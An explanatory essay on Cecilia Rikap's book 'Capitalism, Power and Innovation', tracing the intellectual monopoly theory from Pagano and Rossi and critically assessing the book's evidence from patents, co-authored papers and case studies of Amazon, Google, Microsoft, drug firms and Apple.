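# Cecilia Rikap's "Capitalism, Power and Innovation: Intellectual Monopoly Capitalism Uncovered" (2021)

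## What is the book about, and where does its central idea come from?

In *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021), the economist Cecilia Rikap argues that the largest corporations get their power from a lasting and growing monopoly over parts of society's knowledge. Universities, start-ups and suppliers produce much of that knowledge, and the corporations turn it into assets that they alone control. Rikap calls such a corporation an intellectual monopoly. Her name for the wider system, intellectual monopoly capitalism, comes from the Italian economist Ugo Pagano.

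Rikap has a doctorate in economics from the Universidad de Buenos Aires. When Routledge published the book in March 2021, she was a researcher at CONICET, Argentina's national research council. She is now an associate professor at University College London, according to her profile at the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET).

*Capitalism, Power and Innovation* has 14 chapters. After the introduction, chapters 2 to 5 develop the theory and examine its consequences for the knowledge commons (knowledge that anyone may use), the United States and China, and research universities. Chapters 6 to 10 cover the drug companies Pfizer, Novartis and Roche, then Apple, Amazon and the State Grid Corporation of China, a state-owned electricity utility, and end with a chapter on workers. The last four chapters cover the periphery and semi-periphery, the countries with a subordinate or intermediate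 place in the world economy. They include studies of Singapore and the University of Buenos Aires, and the final chapter discusses political remedies.

### Rent, intangible assets and shared knowledge

In this literature, rent means income from controlling something others need and cannot easily reproduce, rather than from producing something. For example, the owner of the only bridge over a river collects rent whenever somebody pays to cross, even after the tolls have repaid the cost of building it. An intangible asset is a non-physical thing that a firm controls and earns from, such as a patent, a trademark, software, secret know-how or exclusive data. Rikap uses the term "intellectual rent" for the rent a firm earns by turning knowledge or data into an exclusive asset.

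Knowledge is what economists call a non-rival good, because any number of people can use it at once without using it up. Suppose that several university laboratories publish studies of a plant compound that reduces inflammation. Any chemist can work from those studies without leaving less for others. A company then finds a way to make the compound into a stable tablet, and patents the tablet. The studies remain public, but until the patent expires nobody else may make or sell the tablet without the company's permission. The company can therefore charge for a product that depends on all the earlier research, though it added only one step. *Power, Knowledge and Technology in a Finite World* (Cirillo, Durand and colleagues, 2025), an article that Rikap co-wrote, describes a real case in which patents and licensing deals turned publicly funded research on CRISPR-Cas9, a tool for editing genes,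 into private assets. The University of California and the Broad Institute have fought over those assets in court.

The same article gives reasons to doubt the textbook view. Firms differ in their ability to absorb new findings, and much of what a workforce knows is unwritten, so knowledge does not flow to everyone who might want it. These obstacles limit who can use knowledge, but they do not show that using it depletes it. They still matter for Rikap's argument, because they could let a firm keep its lead over rivals even if its patents lapsed.

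Rikap's book reports that intangibles made up 17% of the assets of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, in 1975 and 84% in 2018. Rikap (2022), in *From global value chains to corporate production and innovation systems*, put the share at 90% for 2020. The Siena economists Pagano and Rossi (2009), in *The crash of the knowledge economy*, had used an earlier version of this ratio and warned that it is rough. Accountants do not agree on how to value intangibles, so analysts often subtract a firm's physical assets from its stock market value. The remainder reflects investors' hopes as well as knowledge, so a rising stock market can increase it without any new patents.

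### "Super-tariffs" and the crisis of 2008

Rikap inherited the argument from Pagano and Rossi, who developed it to explain the 2008 financial crisis. They started from the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which governments signed in 1994 as part of the treaty that founded the World Trade Organization (WTO). TRIPS required every WTO member to protect patents, copyright and trademarks to a common minimum standard. Earlier intellectual property treaties had lacked an effective means of enforcement, but under TRIPS a country that tolerated copying could, in extreme cases, lose access to international trade.

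Pagano and Rossi called the resulting rights "super-tariffs". An ordinary tariff makes a foreign product more expensive, whereas a worldwide patent can stop a firm from making the product at all, or force it to pay for a licence first. American firms already owned large stocks of patents, and China could compete through low wages. Japan and the former "Asian tigers", the fast-growing economies of East Asia, had neither advantage to offset these barriers, and many investments there stopped being worthwhile. Later, American firms also began to block one another. A new product may need permission from many patent owners, and a firm that has to bargain with each of them may give up. Each firm also had reason to accumulate patents in self-defence, although all of them would have done better if none had. In Pagano and Rossi's account, this "investment strike" left savings without a productive use,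 and the resulting glut mainly affected the United States, where inadequate regulation made matters worse.

Pagano and Rossi's figures, largely from the International Monetary Fund, show that investment in East Asia fell by more than 10 percentage points of GDP from the mid-1990s, while the saving rate of emerging Asia outside China stayed fairly stable. Falling investment therefore explains that region's surplus savings better than rising thrift does. But the figures do not show that patent rights caused the fall. The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 is an obvious alternative cause, and Pagano and Rossi left the empirical test of their hypothesis to later work. They also conceded that the American half of their argument is difficult to prove, because it requires a comparison with an imaginary economy without such rights.

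Pagano (2014), in *The crisis of intellectual monopoly capitalism*, widened the hypothesis into an account of a new kind of capitalism and gave it its name. In Pagano's account, owning knowledge gives a firm a wider monopoly than owning machinery. Rivals can build their own version of a loom that a firm owns, but if the firm owns the design and the right holds everywhere, no rival in any country may build one until the right expires. Pagano writes of hierarchy as well as monopoly prices because firms that own such knowledge have power over the firms and workers that need it to produce. Since TRIPS, on this account, closed science and closed markets have gained ground on open markets and on open science, in which researchers publish their results for anyone to use. Over the long run, Pagano expects inequality, stagnation and financialisation (the growing weight of finance in the economy).

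The hierarchy also tends to reproduce itself, because a firm without patents has little room to develop its technology, and its weak technology then leaves it with little to patent. Pagano (2026) later restated this point in *The corporation from the Middle Ages to intellectual monopoly capitalism*.

### From patents to global value chains

Durand and Milberg (2019), in *Intellectual monopoly in global value chains*, examined how a company comes to dominate factories it does not own, which patents alone do not explain. A global value chain is a production process shared by firms in several countries and coordinated by a lead firm. Durand and Milberg still counted legal monopoly as one source of the lead firm's power, but they pointed out that TRIPS left governments a good deal of freedom. The agreement does not define an invention, and India could refuse patents on new uses of known compounds.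 The United States and other rich countries then sought stricter terms in bilateral and regional trade agreements. In 2016, industrialised countries received $323 billion in international payments for the use of intellectual property, while low- and middle-income countries received $3 billion.

The lead firm also has advantages that don't depend on patents. A phone's components, assembly and software are worth more together than apart, and a company that has paid for the information systems to combine them can claim a large share of the gain. The firm with the design also takes a growing share of the benefit as output rises, because one design can be used for any number of units. A $1 million shirt design adds $10 to the cost of each shirt when the chain makes 100,000 of them, but only $1 when it makes a million. Sewing needs labour and machinery for every shirt, so its cost per shirt falls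 much less.

Data widen the gap. Durand and Milberg describe how the retailer Walmart gathers data on a million customer transactions an hour and on the operations of more than 17,500 suppliers. A supplier can see the sales of its own products and improve its planning, but Walmart learns far more from the exchange because it can see the sales and operations of all its suppliers.

This change of focus also led Durand and Milberg to read older evidence differently. Pagano and Rossi had cited 1999 research by the economist Joanne Oxley as a sign that the strength of patent protection influences foreign investment. Durand and Milberg found no empirical support for the view that stricter protection attracts more foreign investment. They instead took from Oxley's research the finding that American firms exercise less direct control over their foreign partners where protection is strong. This fits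 an economy of outsourcing, because a company that trusts the courts to protect its designs has less need to own the factory.

### What Rikap keeps and what changes

Rikap keeps the central claim that a few firms have concentrated productive knowledge in their own hands. She also keeps the link with stagnation and most of the history, which runs from the value chains of the 1970s through the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, an American law that allowed the patenting of publicly funded research, to TRIPS. *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* compares a decline in economic growth since the 1970s with a steep rise in American patents since the 1990s, and Rikap concludes that innovation and growth are no longer linked, at least in part because of intellectual monopolies. These two trends alone cannot establish that cause, and Rikap grants that patents are an insufficient measure of innovation.

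Rikap's larger change to Pagano's idea is to treat the firm itself as the intellectual monopoly, so long as it keeps renewing its control over knowledge. For Pagano, the monopoly is chiefly a legal right over an item of knowledge. By Rikap's account, Pagano's evidence concerns intellectual property rights, and later authors, including Rikap, added three ways in which a firm extends its control: appropriating knowledge that others produced, centralising data, and keeping to itself the knowledge of how to reintegrate dispersed production. Such a firm need not dominate the markets where it sells. Rikap's example, in a 2021 summary of the book for the blog Developing Economics, is Amazon's marketplace, where Amazon sells alongside millions of other sellers. In the *Introduction*, Rikap describes an intellectual monopoly's power as going beyond setting prices and extending to production and science.

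The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine use "intellectual monopoly" more narrowly, for the control that patents and copyright give to the producers of ideas. In a passage from the book reproduced in C4SIF's *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2022), Rikap agrees with them that innovation does not require such rights, but adds that technology giants also profit from open-source software, which anyone may use. Patents do not guarantee rent either. Rikap's interviews at two Singaporean universities showed that both were patenting more of their research but earning very little from it. In some industries, companies can easily work around a patent, and infringement lawsuits are slow and expensive. Rikap therefore emphasises knowledge predation, in which a stronger organisation takes knowledge that others produced or helped to produce, and which she thinks is missing from other analyses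 of intangibles.

The wider definition changes the remedy. Pagano and Rossi proposed that governments buy patents and release the knowledge to the public. If a firm's hold also rests on secret data and exclusive know-how, a patent buyout removes only part of it. In summarizing the book, Rikap goes further and proposes treating digital platforms as global public goods. The wider definition also makes the theory harder to check, because secret know-how leaves few public records, unlike patents, which anyone can count.

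Pagano's position has since moved closer to Rikap's. In an April 2026 article, he thanks Rikap for comments and cites the 2021 book for the observation that large firms delegate parts of innovation, as well as production, to outsiders. He gives finance a bigger role than Rikap's three mechanisms do. He argues that patents make poor collateral for bank loans, so firms that own them rely on shareholders, who press the firms to turn still more knowledge into tradable assets. He also describes military secrecy as a structural part of the system and argues that artificial intelligence lets companies extract and own their workers' expertise.

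Pagano is now more confident about the older question of stagnation than the evidence allows. World investment rose for about five years after TRIPS and then declined until 2008, which the 2026 article presents as confirmation of the earlier forecast. But this had all happened by the time Pagano and Rossi wrote in 2009, so it cannot independently test their hypothesis.

Rikap's book treats intellectual monopoly as a stage within capitalism. Pagano increasingly compares it with feudalism, likening dependent suppliers to vassals and digital platforms to the chartered companies of the colonial era, which governed the markets they traded in. He limits the comparison in two ways. Medieval corporations had missions that their members shared, whereas investors can buy, sell or dissolve a modern corporation. Medieval universities also helped create the open science that, in his view, intellectual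 monopolies are now dismantling.

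## How does a firm become and remain an intellectual monopoly?

Rikap explains why some innovative firms have kept an advantage that economists usually expect to fade. In the account the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter made famous, a firm with a better product earns extra profit until rivals copy the product or somebody invents a better one. Rikap's explanation begins with laws and policies that, from about 1980, let companies own more knowledge. Companies that were already ahead learned more easily than their rivals, and they used their lead to direct and profit from research in other organisations. More recently, data and machine learning have sped up this cycle.

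### Laws that made knowledge easier to own

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let American universities pass their patents on publicly funded research to companies through exclusive licences or joint ventures. An exclusive licence allows only one company to use a discovery that taxpayers financed. That same year, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* allowed a patent on a living organism. Rikap recounts that other changes extended protection to software and architectural work and increased the penalties for infringement. TRIPS then spread similar rules abroad.

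American competition policy weakened over the same period, as regulators began judging dominant companies mainly by their effect on consumer prices. In *Intellectual monopolies as a new pattern of innovation and technological regime*, Rikap (2024) argues that this test favoured technology companies, which offer many services free, and drug companies that sell to governments rather than directly to patients. Gaps between national tax systems also helped, because a company can move a patent to a low-tax country more easily than it can move a factory.

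Rikap also argues that the state, and not only free markets, produced America's technological lead. Public agencies funded the projects behind the internet and GPS, and the government promoted American multinationals partly to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, then Japan and now China. Policy encouraged small firms as well. In 1977 Congress chose not to regulate research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. It cut capital gains tax sharply in 1978, and in 1979 pension funds gained permission to invest in venture capital. Money then flowed into biotechnology and computing start-ups. Many of the biotechnology start-ups became suppliers of research to the older drug companies instead of displacing them.

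All these rules applied to American firms in general, so they cannot explain by themselves why particular firms stayed in front.

### Why the gap widens

Rikap's explanation relies on absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to take in and use outside knowledge, which depends on what the firm already knows. Suppose a university publishes a better method for recognising images. A company with hundreds of machine-learning engineers can soon use the method in its products, while a furniture maker that reads the same article can't use it. The first company's profits then pay for more research, which prepares the company to use the next discovery.

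In a 2022 lecture, *The Political Crossroads of Digital Capitalism*, Rikap compares Schumpeter's pattern of innovation with intellectual monopoly. In Schumpeter's pattern, one firm innovates, the others adopt the innovation or leave the market, and later a different firm innovates. Under intellectual monopoly, the same firm innovates in every period. "Complier" firms adopt some of its innovations one period later and always pay rent for them. "Laggard" firms adopt an innovation only occasionally, after a longer delay, or leave the market.

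Baines and Hager (2024), in *Rentiership and intellectual monopoly in contemporary capitalism*, trace both terms to pages 34–37 of Rikap's book. They add that firms focused on factories and equipment tend to become more dependent on a lead firm's orders. In the worst case, such a firm makes a generic part that the lead firm could easily buy elsewhere.

As evidence that leading innovators keep their lead, Rikap's introduction cites an annual list of the top 100 innovators that the data company Clarivate began in 2011. By 2018–19, only 204 organisations had ever made the list. Of these, 35 had appeared every year, and the other 169 had shared the remaining 65 places. Clarivate ranks organisations by their number of patents and by the patents' success, global reach and influence. These criteria favour large firms that patent steadily, so some of the persistence comes from the method.

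Other figures in the introduction support this. Intangibles already made up 80% of S&P 500 companies' assets by 2005, so most of the rise in their share since 1975 had happened by then, but their value more than doubled between 2005 and 2018. The largest 0.001% of corporations earn about a third of all corporate profits. An OECD study of 26 countries found that between 2001 and 2014, mark-ups (the margin of price over cost) rose mainly among firms whose mark-ups were already highest and stayed flat in the bottom half.

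These measures of concentration would be the same if every leading firm had made all its discoveries in its own laboratories, so they cannot show that firms took knowledge from others.

In a 2024 article, Rikap tested more directly whether leaders stay in place by comparing almost 500,000 patents from 2013 and 2022 in four fields.

| Field | Organisations in the top 10 patent owners in both years | Share of 2022 patents held by the top 1% of owners | Share of 2022 patents held by new owners |
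|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 7 | 38% | 41% |
| Electric digital data processing | 4 | 60% | 42% |
| Engines, pumps and turbines | 8 | 55% | 30% |
| Fertilisers | 3 | 14% | 72% |

Rikap expected pharmaceuticals and data processing to combine a stable group of leaders with many newcomers below them. Pharmaceuticals fits well because its leaders were almost as stable as those in engines, yet newcomers held more of the patents. Data processing fits less well because six of the top ten changed. Rikap attributes this to the rise of Chinese technology companies and State Grid, which pushed Apple, LG, Intel and Canon out of the top ten. She classes the Chinese newcomers as intellectual monopolies too, so the field remained concentrated under partly different leaders. But if a leader's advantage keeps widening, newcomers should rarely overtake it. These firms did so within a decade, with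 their government's protection and support.

### Research by others, profits for the leader

Since the 1980s, companies have found it easier to divide research into steps, or modules, for different organisations. In drug development, a start-up may identify a promising molecule while a university studies how it works. The large drug company knows how to run clinical trials, win approval and persuade doctors to prescribe the drug. The start-up and its investors bear much of the risk of failure, and if the molecule succeeds, the large company can license it or buy the start-up. Rikap sees this division of labour as the main difference from Schumpeter's later work, in which big firms do most of the research in their own laboratories.

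Rikap calls the resulting network a corporate innovation system, a term from *Big Tech, knowledge predation and the implications for development* (2020), an article she wrote with the economist Bengt-Åke Lundvall. It consists of all the innovation networks, usually global, that one intellectual monopoly organises and controls. Its other members are subordinate organisations such as universities, public institutes and innovating companies. The monopoly sets the general direction of research and the results it wants, but leaves its partners some freedom over how to achieve them. Each partner typically knows its own module of the research well and may know little about the others, so only the monopoly can combine the modules.

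Rikap's 2022 article describes knowledge predation as the leader using its superior position to turn jointly produced knowledge into its own intangible asset. The book's introduction briefly defines predation as "a direct relation of spoliation", or plunder. The American economist Thorstein Veblen had earlier written about predation in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). Predation is how a firm acquires the asset, while rent is the income it then earns from it. A company that discovered a drug entirely by itself and charged a high price under patent would collect rent without committing predation.

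It is unclear whether "plunder" is the right word when everyone has agreed to the deal. Universities sign research contracts, start-ups accept investment, and open-source programmers deliberately let anyone use their code. Marxist Sociology's *Intellectual monopoly capitalism and the university* (2020) argues that once a few firms have turned knowledge into assets, other firms have no better option than subordination. That is plausible for a start-up that cannot afford clinical trials. It is less convincing for open-source software, because the code remains available to everyone after a large company has used it. The complaint there is that the company profits from the shared code while keeping its own additions secret.

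Rikap also describes predation as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. That fits how income from a finished product is divided, but not necessarily the decision to work together. A start-up may receive a small share of the profits and still do better than it would have alone.

Small research firms often earn little. Baines and Hager found that pharmaceuticals and technology are among the American industries where profits are most unequal, with many small, innovative companies below the leaders making no profit. Rikap calls such companies, which own many intangibles for their size but have low profit margins, "subordinated innovating firms." But low profits alone do not show that a leader has taken the gains, because a young research company normally loses money until it has something to sell.

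Investment records show some of the links between leaders and small firms. By June 2023, at least one of 15 large technology and drug companies was among the top five investors in 2,856 other firms. Of these, 1,267 had five investors or fewer, and Microsoft was an investor in 392 of those. Rikap sees this as a way to influence a firm's research without buying the firm. Her source, the business database Crunchbase, does not list how much each investor paid, so it cannot be used to measure how much influence the investments gave.

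### Planning beyond the firm's own property

In Adam Smith's pin factory, the classic example of planned work, the owner decides who does what, while outside the factory independent producers meet in the market. Rikap argues that leading corporations now plan much of what happens outside them too. They decide prices, quality standards, credit terms and exclusivity clauses, and the smaller firm can only accept or reject the contract. Where a contract can't cover everything, the leading corporation supervises the work directly, as Apple does with its assemblers.

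Rikap describes the position of these smaller firms using the French economist Charles Bettelheim's distinction between possession and property. A supplier possesses its factory because it can run the machines, but it partly lacks property in the full sense because another company largely decides what happens to the output. Rikap therefore sees the whole system that a leader plans as the real unit of capitalist production, whatever the legal boundaries between its members. The leader keeps in-house only what it needs to preserve its monopoly over knowledge. For Amazon this includes warehouses and data centres, while large drug companies outsource even most of their research.

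This is also why Rikap thinks an intellectual monopoly can exist in a competitive market. Thousands of merchants may sell similar kettles on a website and force one another's prices down. The website's owner can see every sale, write the rules and charge a fee, and more competition among the merchants does not weaken that position. Rikap says a monopoly over knowledge usually, but not always, leads to market concentration too.

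Amazon's marketplace, her main example, only partly supports this. The market for kettles may be competitive, but Amazon also sells merchants access to its customers, and it may dominate that market. If it does, ordinary market power could explain much of its profit. A clearer example would be a firm that has exclusive knowledge but faces strong rivals in everything it sells.

### Data as a "method of invention"

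A method of invention makes many later inventions easier, whereas most inventions improve only one product or process. Rikap takes the phrase from the economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern, who applied it in 2018 to deep learning, a form of machine learning that finds patterns in large amounts of data. Companies can use the same technique to forecast demand, recommend products or search for drugs.

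A firm with exclusive data can start a cycle in which it trains algorithms on the data, uses them to improve its services or enter new markets, and gathers more data from the new customers. Data on production, sales and consumption also help it plan its suppliers' work. In *Tech Giants as Intellectual Monopolies*, Rikap and Lundvall (2021) therefore place data-driven firms at the highest degree of intellectual monopoly.

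Cloud computing, in which customers rent storage and computing power, may extend the cycle to other companies' data. In Social Europe's *Intellectual monopoly capitalism* (2021), Durand and Rikap report that the share of the world's stored data held in the public clouds of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba rose from 4.9% in 2015 to 22.8% in 2020. They argue that these companies' algorithms can learn from customers' data even without direct access to the customers. The storage figures do not show how often this happens, because a company that stores a customer's data may not have permission to train on it.

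Secrecy helps to protect the lead. Durand and Rikap note that only 15% of research papers on artificial intelligence disclosed their code. Because patents don't cover what firms keep secret, they are a poor test of this part of the theory, and the turnover among data-processing leaders is weaker evidence against it than it first seems. Rikap still needs other evidence that leaders in data are harder to overtake than leaders elsewhere.

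### Universities and states on both sides

Chapter 5 of the book places research universities "between subordination and intellectual monopoly". Many are subordinate, supplying knowledge to corporate innovation systems and receiving little of the resulting income. Even when a university co-owns a patent, Rikap warns, the benefit may go to only some of the owners. In *The Direct Subordination of Universities to the Accumulation of Capital*, Rikap and colleagues argue that it is outdated to see universities as detached from the market and only indirectly involved in making profits.

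A few leading universities have more power than others. Research from 2021 that Rikap cites found that a small group of them, together with large drug companies, sets the main research agenda in health and biomedicine. Rikap calls universities that profit from knowledge produced in poorer countries "academic intellectual monopolies". The Bayh-Dole Act made this dual position possible by giving universities patents to sell and a reason to seek corporate buyers.

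In chapter 4, Rikap examines how the American and Chinese states interact with their intellectual monopolies. The two countries accounted for 90% of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms in 2019. The American government funds research, restricts exports of important technologies to China and takes advice from the companies. In 2021 a national commission on artificial intelligence, chaired by Google's former chairman Eric Schmidt and including members from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, urged the government to confront China's ambition to lead the field by 2030. China protected its own technology companies while they grew. Rikap argues that in the periphery, by contrast, intellectual monopolies routinely bypass weaker states.

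### The claimed effects on growth and workers

In Schumpeter's account, innovation leads to growth because other firms copy it. Rikap argues that intellectual monopolies interrupt this copying. Other firms adopt new techniques late, only in part and for a fee, and some profitable projects never start because someone else owns the necessary knowledge. This would help explain secular stagnation, the term the economist Larry Summers and others use for a long period of weak investment despite low interest rates. A good test would compare how fast new techniques spread in industries with and without intellectual monopolies. Rikap's patent comparison does not do this, because it measures who owns inventions rather than who uses them.

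Rikap argues that when a leader takes a larger share of the income, its suppliers try to recover their losses by paying their workers less or demanding more work from them. The leaders' own employees lose too, she says, but workers in routine jobs and in subordinate firms suffer most. In a 2021 summary of the book, *Intellectual monopoly capitalism and its effects on development*, she goes further and says that most workers earn less than they and their families need to live.

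In support of the wider argument, Rikap's 2022 article cites a rise since the 1980s in the share of American income that goes to owners rather than workers. Weaker unions and foreign competition could also have caused that rise. To isolate the effect of intellectual monopoly, researchers would need to compare wages at similar suppliers that depend on a leader to different degrees.

### Remedies

According to Routledge's description of the book, competition authorities should look beyond consumer prices, and governments should take ownership of global infrastructures that are natural monopolies, which one provider can run more cheaply than several. Public ownership could keep that cost advantage, which breaking up the provider would sacrifice. Rikap doubts that stricter competition policy is enough, since more competition among sellers would not change who holds the knowledge. She also opposes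 treating data as each individual's property, as she thinks some privacy laws do, because this makes knowledge still more private.

If leading firms are the best at using what others publish, as Rikap's theory implies, free access to knowledge may help them most. She therefore wants reform to cover the use of knowledge as well as access to it, and she calls for free public education alongside open research. She also praises Sci-Hub, a website that offers academic articles for free, as a democratising development policy.

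Rikap applies the same reasoning to poorer countries. Public spending on science can subsidise foreign corporations if local firms cannot use the results. She therefore criticises policies that aim only to catch up technologically or to win a better place in global value chains. She wants peripheral countries to set their own research agendas and limit the extraction of their data, knowledge and natural resources.

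After the book appeared, Rikap and Durand also called for automatic patent waivers where free knowledge could ease health, social or ecological crises, and for compulsory yearly audits of large algorithmic systems. In her 2022 lecture, Rikap added a progressive tax on the owners of databases built from other people's data.

Most of these measures need governments to act against the companies, but Rikap herself says that the two most powerful governments work closely with them. Public ownership could also give a state new means of surveillance. Durand and Rikap acknowledge that danger in China, but argue that it does not justify leaving essential data in private hands. They do not say which institution would run a platform owned by the whole world. Rikap expects change only if unions and social movements fight for it, and she concedes that organising labour globally is "much easier said than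 done".

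## What do the case studies show, and how good is the evidence?

In her case studies, Rikap looks for evidence that leading firms take knowledge from others. Her main method is to compare the organisations whose researchers co-author scientific papers with a firm to those that co-own the firm's patents. She treats joint papers as a sign of who did the research, and patents as a sign of who can charge for it. When many organisations co-author papers with a firm but almost none co-own its patents, she infers knowledge predation.

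Suppose engineers from a university and a retailer publish a paper on how robots can grip soft objects. Two years later, the retailer patents a warehouse robot in its own name. The university is a co-author of the paper but not an owner of the patent, so the case would count as evidence of predation.

### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

In *Amazon*, Rikap (2022) collected the scientific papers that Amazon and its subsidiaries had published by the end of 2018, and the patents they had obtained between 1996 and February 2018. Amazon published little at first, but its output rose from 20 papers in 2012 to 121 in 2017, its busiest year. Its co-authors came from almost 600 organisations, including universities, public institutes, start-ups and other large technology companies.

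Amazon co-owned only 13 of its 10,243 patents (0.13%) with other companies, including Oracle and Samsung, and none with a university. About a third of the patents also list individuals as owners, but those named most often, including Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, worked for Amazon or its subsidiaries, so they were not outside partners.

Rikap also mapped the 49 organisations that co-authored most often with Amazon. The map shows that some partners led Amazon to others. For example, Amazon published with Korea University through its work with the University of Maryland. Rikap argues that Amazon profits from knowing which organisation can contribute to each step of a project. The links could also arise because academics bring in colleagues they already know.

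Rikap and Lundvall made the same comparison for three companies, with slightly different cut-off dates.

| Company | Papers to 2019 | Share with outside co-authors | Patents and applications to 2017 | Share co-owned with other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 824 | 87.3% | 10,063 | 0.1% |
| Microsoft | 17,405 | 78.3% | 76,109 | 0.2% |
| Google | 6,447 | 82.3% | 25,538 | 0.3% |

Microsoft had published with more than 4,000 organisations but shared only 11 patents with universities. Google had published with almost 2,400 and shared three patents with Stanford, the only university that co-owned any of its patents. Rikap and Lundvall also divide the share of co-authored papers by the share of co-owned patents to get an index of asymmetry. The printed values are a hundred times too high for that definition, so the two shares are more reliable than the index.

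### Does the gap measure predation?

The gap looks large partly because these companies have many more patents than papers. Amazon had 719 papers with outside co-authors. If each had led to one jointly owned patent, Amazon would still have co-owned only about 7% of its patents. The same calculation gives 18% for Microsoft and 21% for Google. The actual shares are far below these levels, so the gap still needs explaining, but comparing 87% with 0.1% greatly exaggerates it.

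The companies are also among one another's most frequent co-authors. Microsoft and Google each appear in the other's top ten, and Amazon's top ten includes Microsoft, Google and IBM. If joint papers without joint patents meant predation, Microsoft and Google would be preying on each other. Rikap sensibly describes such cases as technological cooperation between intellectual monopolies. But this means that she can't distinguish cooperation from predation using the numbers alone, and decides between them by looking at how powerful the partner is.

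Joint papers are also public, so a company that publishes with a university gives its rivals a chance to use the results. In much of the world, inventors who publish an invention before applying for a patent lose the right to patent it, and American law gives them only a year after publication to apply. Under Rikap's theory, a leading company still has an advantage because it can absorb and combine published results better than its rivals can, but that advantage comes largely from what the company already had.

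Companies can have ordinary legal reasons to avoid joint patents. In the United States, each co-owner of a patent can normally use it and license it to others without asking the other owners or sharing the income, but all the owners usually have to join a lawsuit to enforce it. A company may reasonably prefer to pay its partner and own the patent alone. *The standard essential patent ownership in the global energy interconnection collaborative innovation*, on Chinese energy projects, advises partners to avoid joint ownership of intellectual property. To show that a deal was unfair, we would need to know what the partner received in return, such as money, equipment or a licence.

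The comparison also omits patents that a university owns alone. If a university patents its part of a joint project and licenses the patent to Amazon, the patent does not appear in Amazon's portfolio. Some joint papers may also involve little outside work. When a doctoral student writes a paper during a summer at Google, the paper may list both Google and the student's university, although Google paid for the work and owns any resulting patent under the employment contract.

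Secrecy is also a problem. A former employee said that Amazon's staff went to scientific conferences mainly to listen and seldom presented their own research. If so, Amazon's papers cover only a small and perhaps unusual part of its research. Patent counts can mislead too because, as Rikap notes, one breakthrough patent can earn a fortune while a thousand others earn nothing.

Rikap defends the use of papers by arguing that patents record only the last steps of an innovation and so leave out organisations that contributed earlier. This is a good reason to look at papers, but it also weakens the inference, because a laboratory that worked only on an early step would not normally expect to own a share of the final invention. A stronger test would match individual papers to later patents and check whether the company had patented ideas that its co-authors helped to develop. It would also need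 a comparison group of ordinary firms, since they may share few patents too.

### Grants, open-source software and Amazon's accounts

Rikap and Lundvall draw more direct evidence from the journalist Gabriel Popkin's interviews with academics who received money from technology companies. The grants were usually small, and Amazon funded only 49 of the more than 800 applications to one call for proposals. Companies avoided discussing new products with the researchers, gave them no access to internal data and usually did not share the profits from products based on the researchers' work. These accounts support the claim that the companies set the terms, but a small grant may be a fair price for research that is unlikely to lead to a product.

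Open-source software shows more clearly how much work outsiders do. In October 2018, about 19,000 developers were taking part in Microsoft's code editor project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop code. Microsoft had 7,700 registered developers on the whole site, so at least 11,300 participants came from elsewhere. Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow had 9,300 participants, at least 3,800 of them outsiders. Rikap and Lundvall argue that the companies gain free labour, early feedback from future cloud customers and influence over technical standards. The outsiders can use the tools too, and the participant counts do not measure which side gains more.

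For Amazon, Rikap adds evidence from outside research. Amazon can see through its cloud business which young companies are suddenly using more computing power, and it invested early in several cloud customers, including the start-ups Animoto and Engine Yard. This is a plausible example of turning customer data into an advantage. Rikap also describes how Amazon used its size to win discounts of up to 70% from delivery companies, which then charged other customers more. Amazon went on to sell storage and delivery to rival merchants who faced those higher prices. This instead shows the bargaining power of a very large buyer, which an old-fashioned department store could also have had.

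Rikap also studied the wording of Amazon's patents. The early ones mostly concern online search and recommendations. Patents related to the Kindle and stock management came next, followed by more on data storage and machine learning. Patents containing common phrases with the word "data" rose from about two a year in 1998–2007 to 312 in 2017, but Amazon's total patenting also grew very quickly, so this count does not show how much more important data became relative to other topics. The range of topics supports Rikap's view that Amazon became a company with many technologies.

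Finally, Rikap explains why Amazon, a supposed monopoly, reported such low profits. Accountants treat research spending as a cost, which lowers reported profit. Amazon's "technology and content" spending, which includes its research, rose from 5% of net sales in 2010 to 12% in 2015. When Rikap adds this spending back to net income, Amazon has a positive margin in every year.

However, the correction goes too far. A company that counted research as an investment would have to deduct part of its past spending each year as the investment lost value, and Rikap makes no such deduction. The category also includes most of the cost of running Amazon's cloud services. She argues that this is investment too, but some of it pays for services that customers use the same year. Amazon's underlying profits were probably higher than it reported, but by less than Rikap's calculation implies.

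### Drug companies and Apple

Chapter 6 covers Pfizer, Novartis and Roche. From the 1970s, large drug companies relied on "blockbusters", drugs for common conditions that could bring in more than $1 billion a year. By the 2000s new blockbusters had become rare and the patents on old ones were running out. According to the book's introduction, the companies responded by buying start-ups and outsourcing almost every step of their research. Patents remain their main source of intellectual rent.

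*Asymmetric Power of the Core* (Rikap, 2019) had already described the innovation networks of large drug companies as crossing national borders, with leaders that have power over the other participants. It also examines why leading companies that compete in technology sometimes cooperate on research. Fewer than 5% of Roche's and Novartis's 150 most frequent co-authors were in Switzerland, where both companies have their headquarters, while about half of Pfizer's were in the United States. These figures confirm that the networks are international, but they are weaker evidence of power, because any large research company in a country as small as Switzerland would need partners abroad.

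Pharmaceuticals should nevertheless be a better test of Rikap's method than software, because a drug's income often depends on a few identifiable patents. Researchers can follow a molecule from a university or start-up to the company that sells it, and can sometimes learn from licences and takeover prices what the original developer received. Counting joint patents would miss much of this, since a drug company can buy or license a start-up's patent without becoming a co-owner.

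SOMO's *The power to profit without producing* applies Rikap's ideas to the industry and finds that subordination is most visible in research clusters such as Boston and the Oxford–Cambridge–London triangle. Start-ups there may also have several large companies to choose from, which would improve their bargaining position.

In chapter 7, Rikap describes Apple as moving from legal rents, which depend on patents and similar rights, towards rents from data. Apple also fits the older pattern of a lead firm in a global value chain. When Apple wants a new production technique, its assembler Foxconn has to adopt it to keep the contract, and Foxconn bears much of the cost and risk. This is good evidence of Apple's power over a supplier, but it does not show a move towards rents from data.

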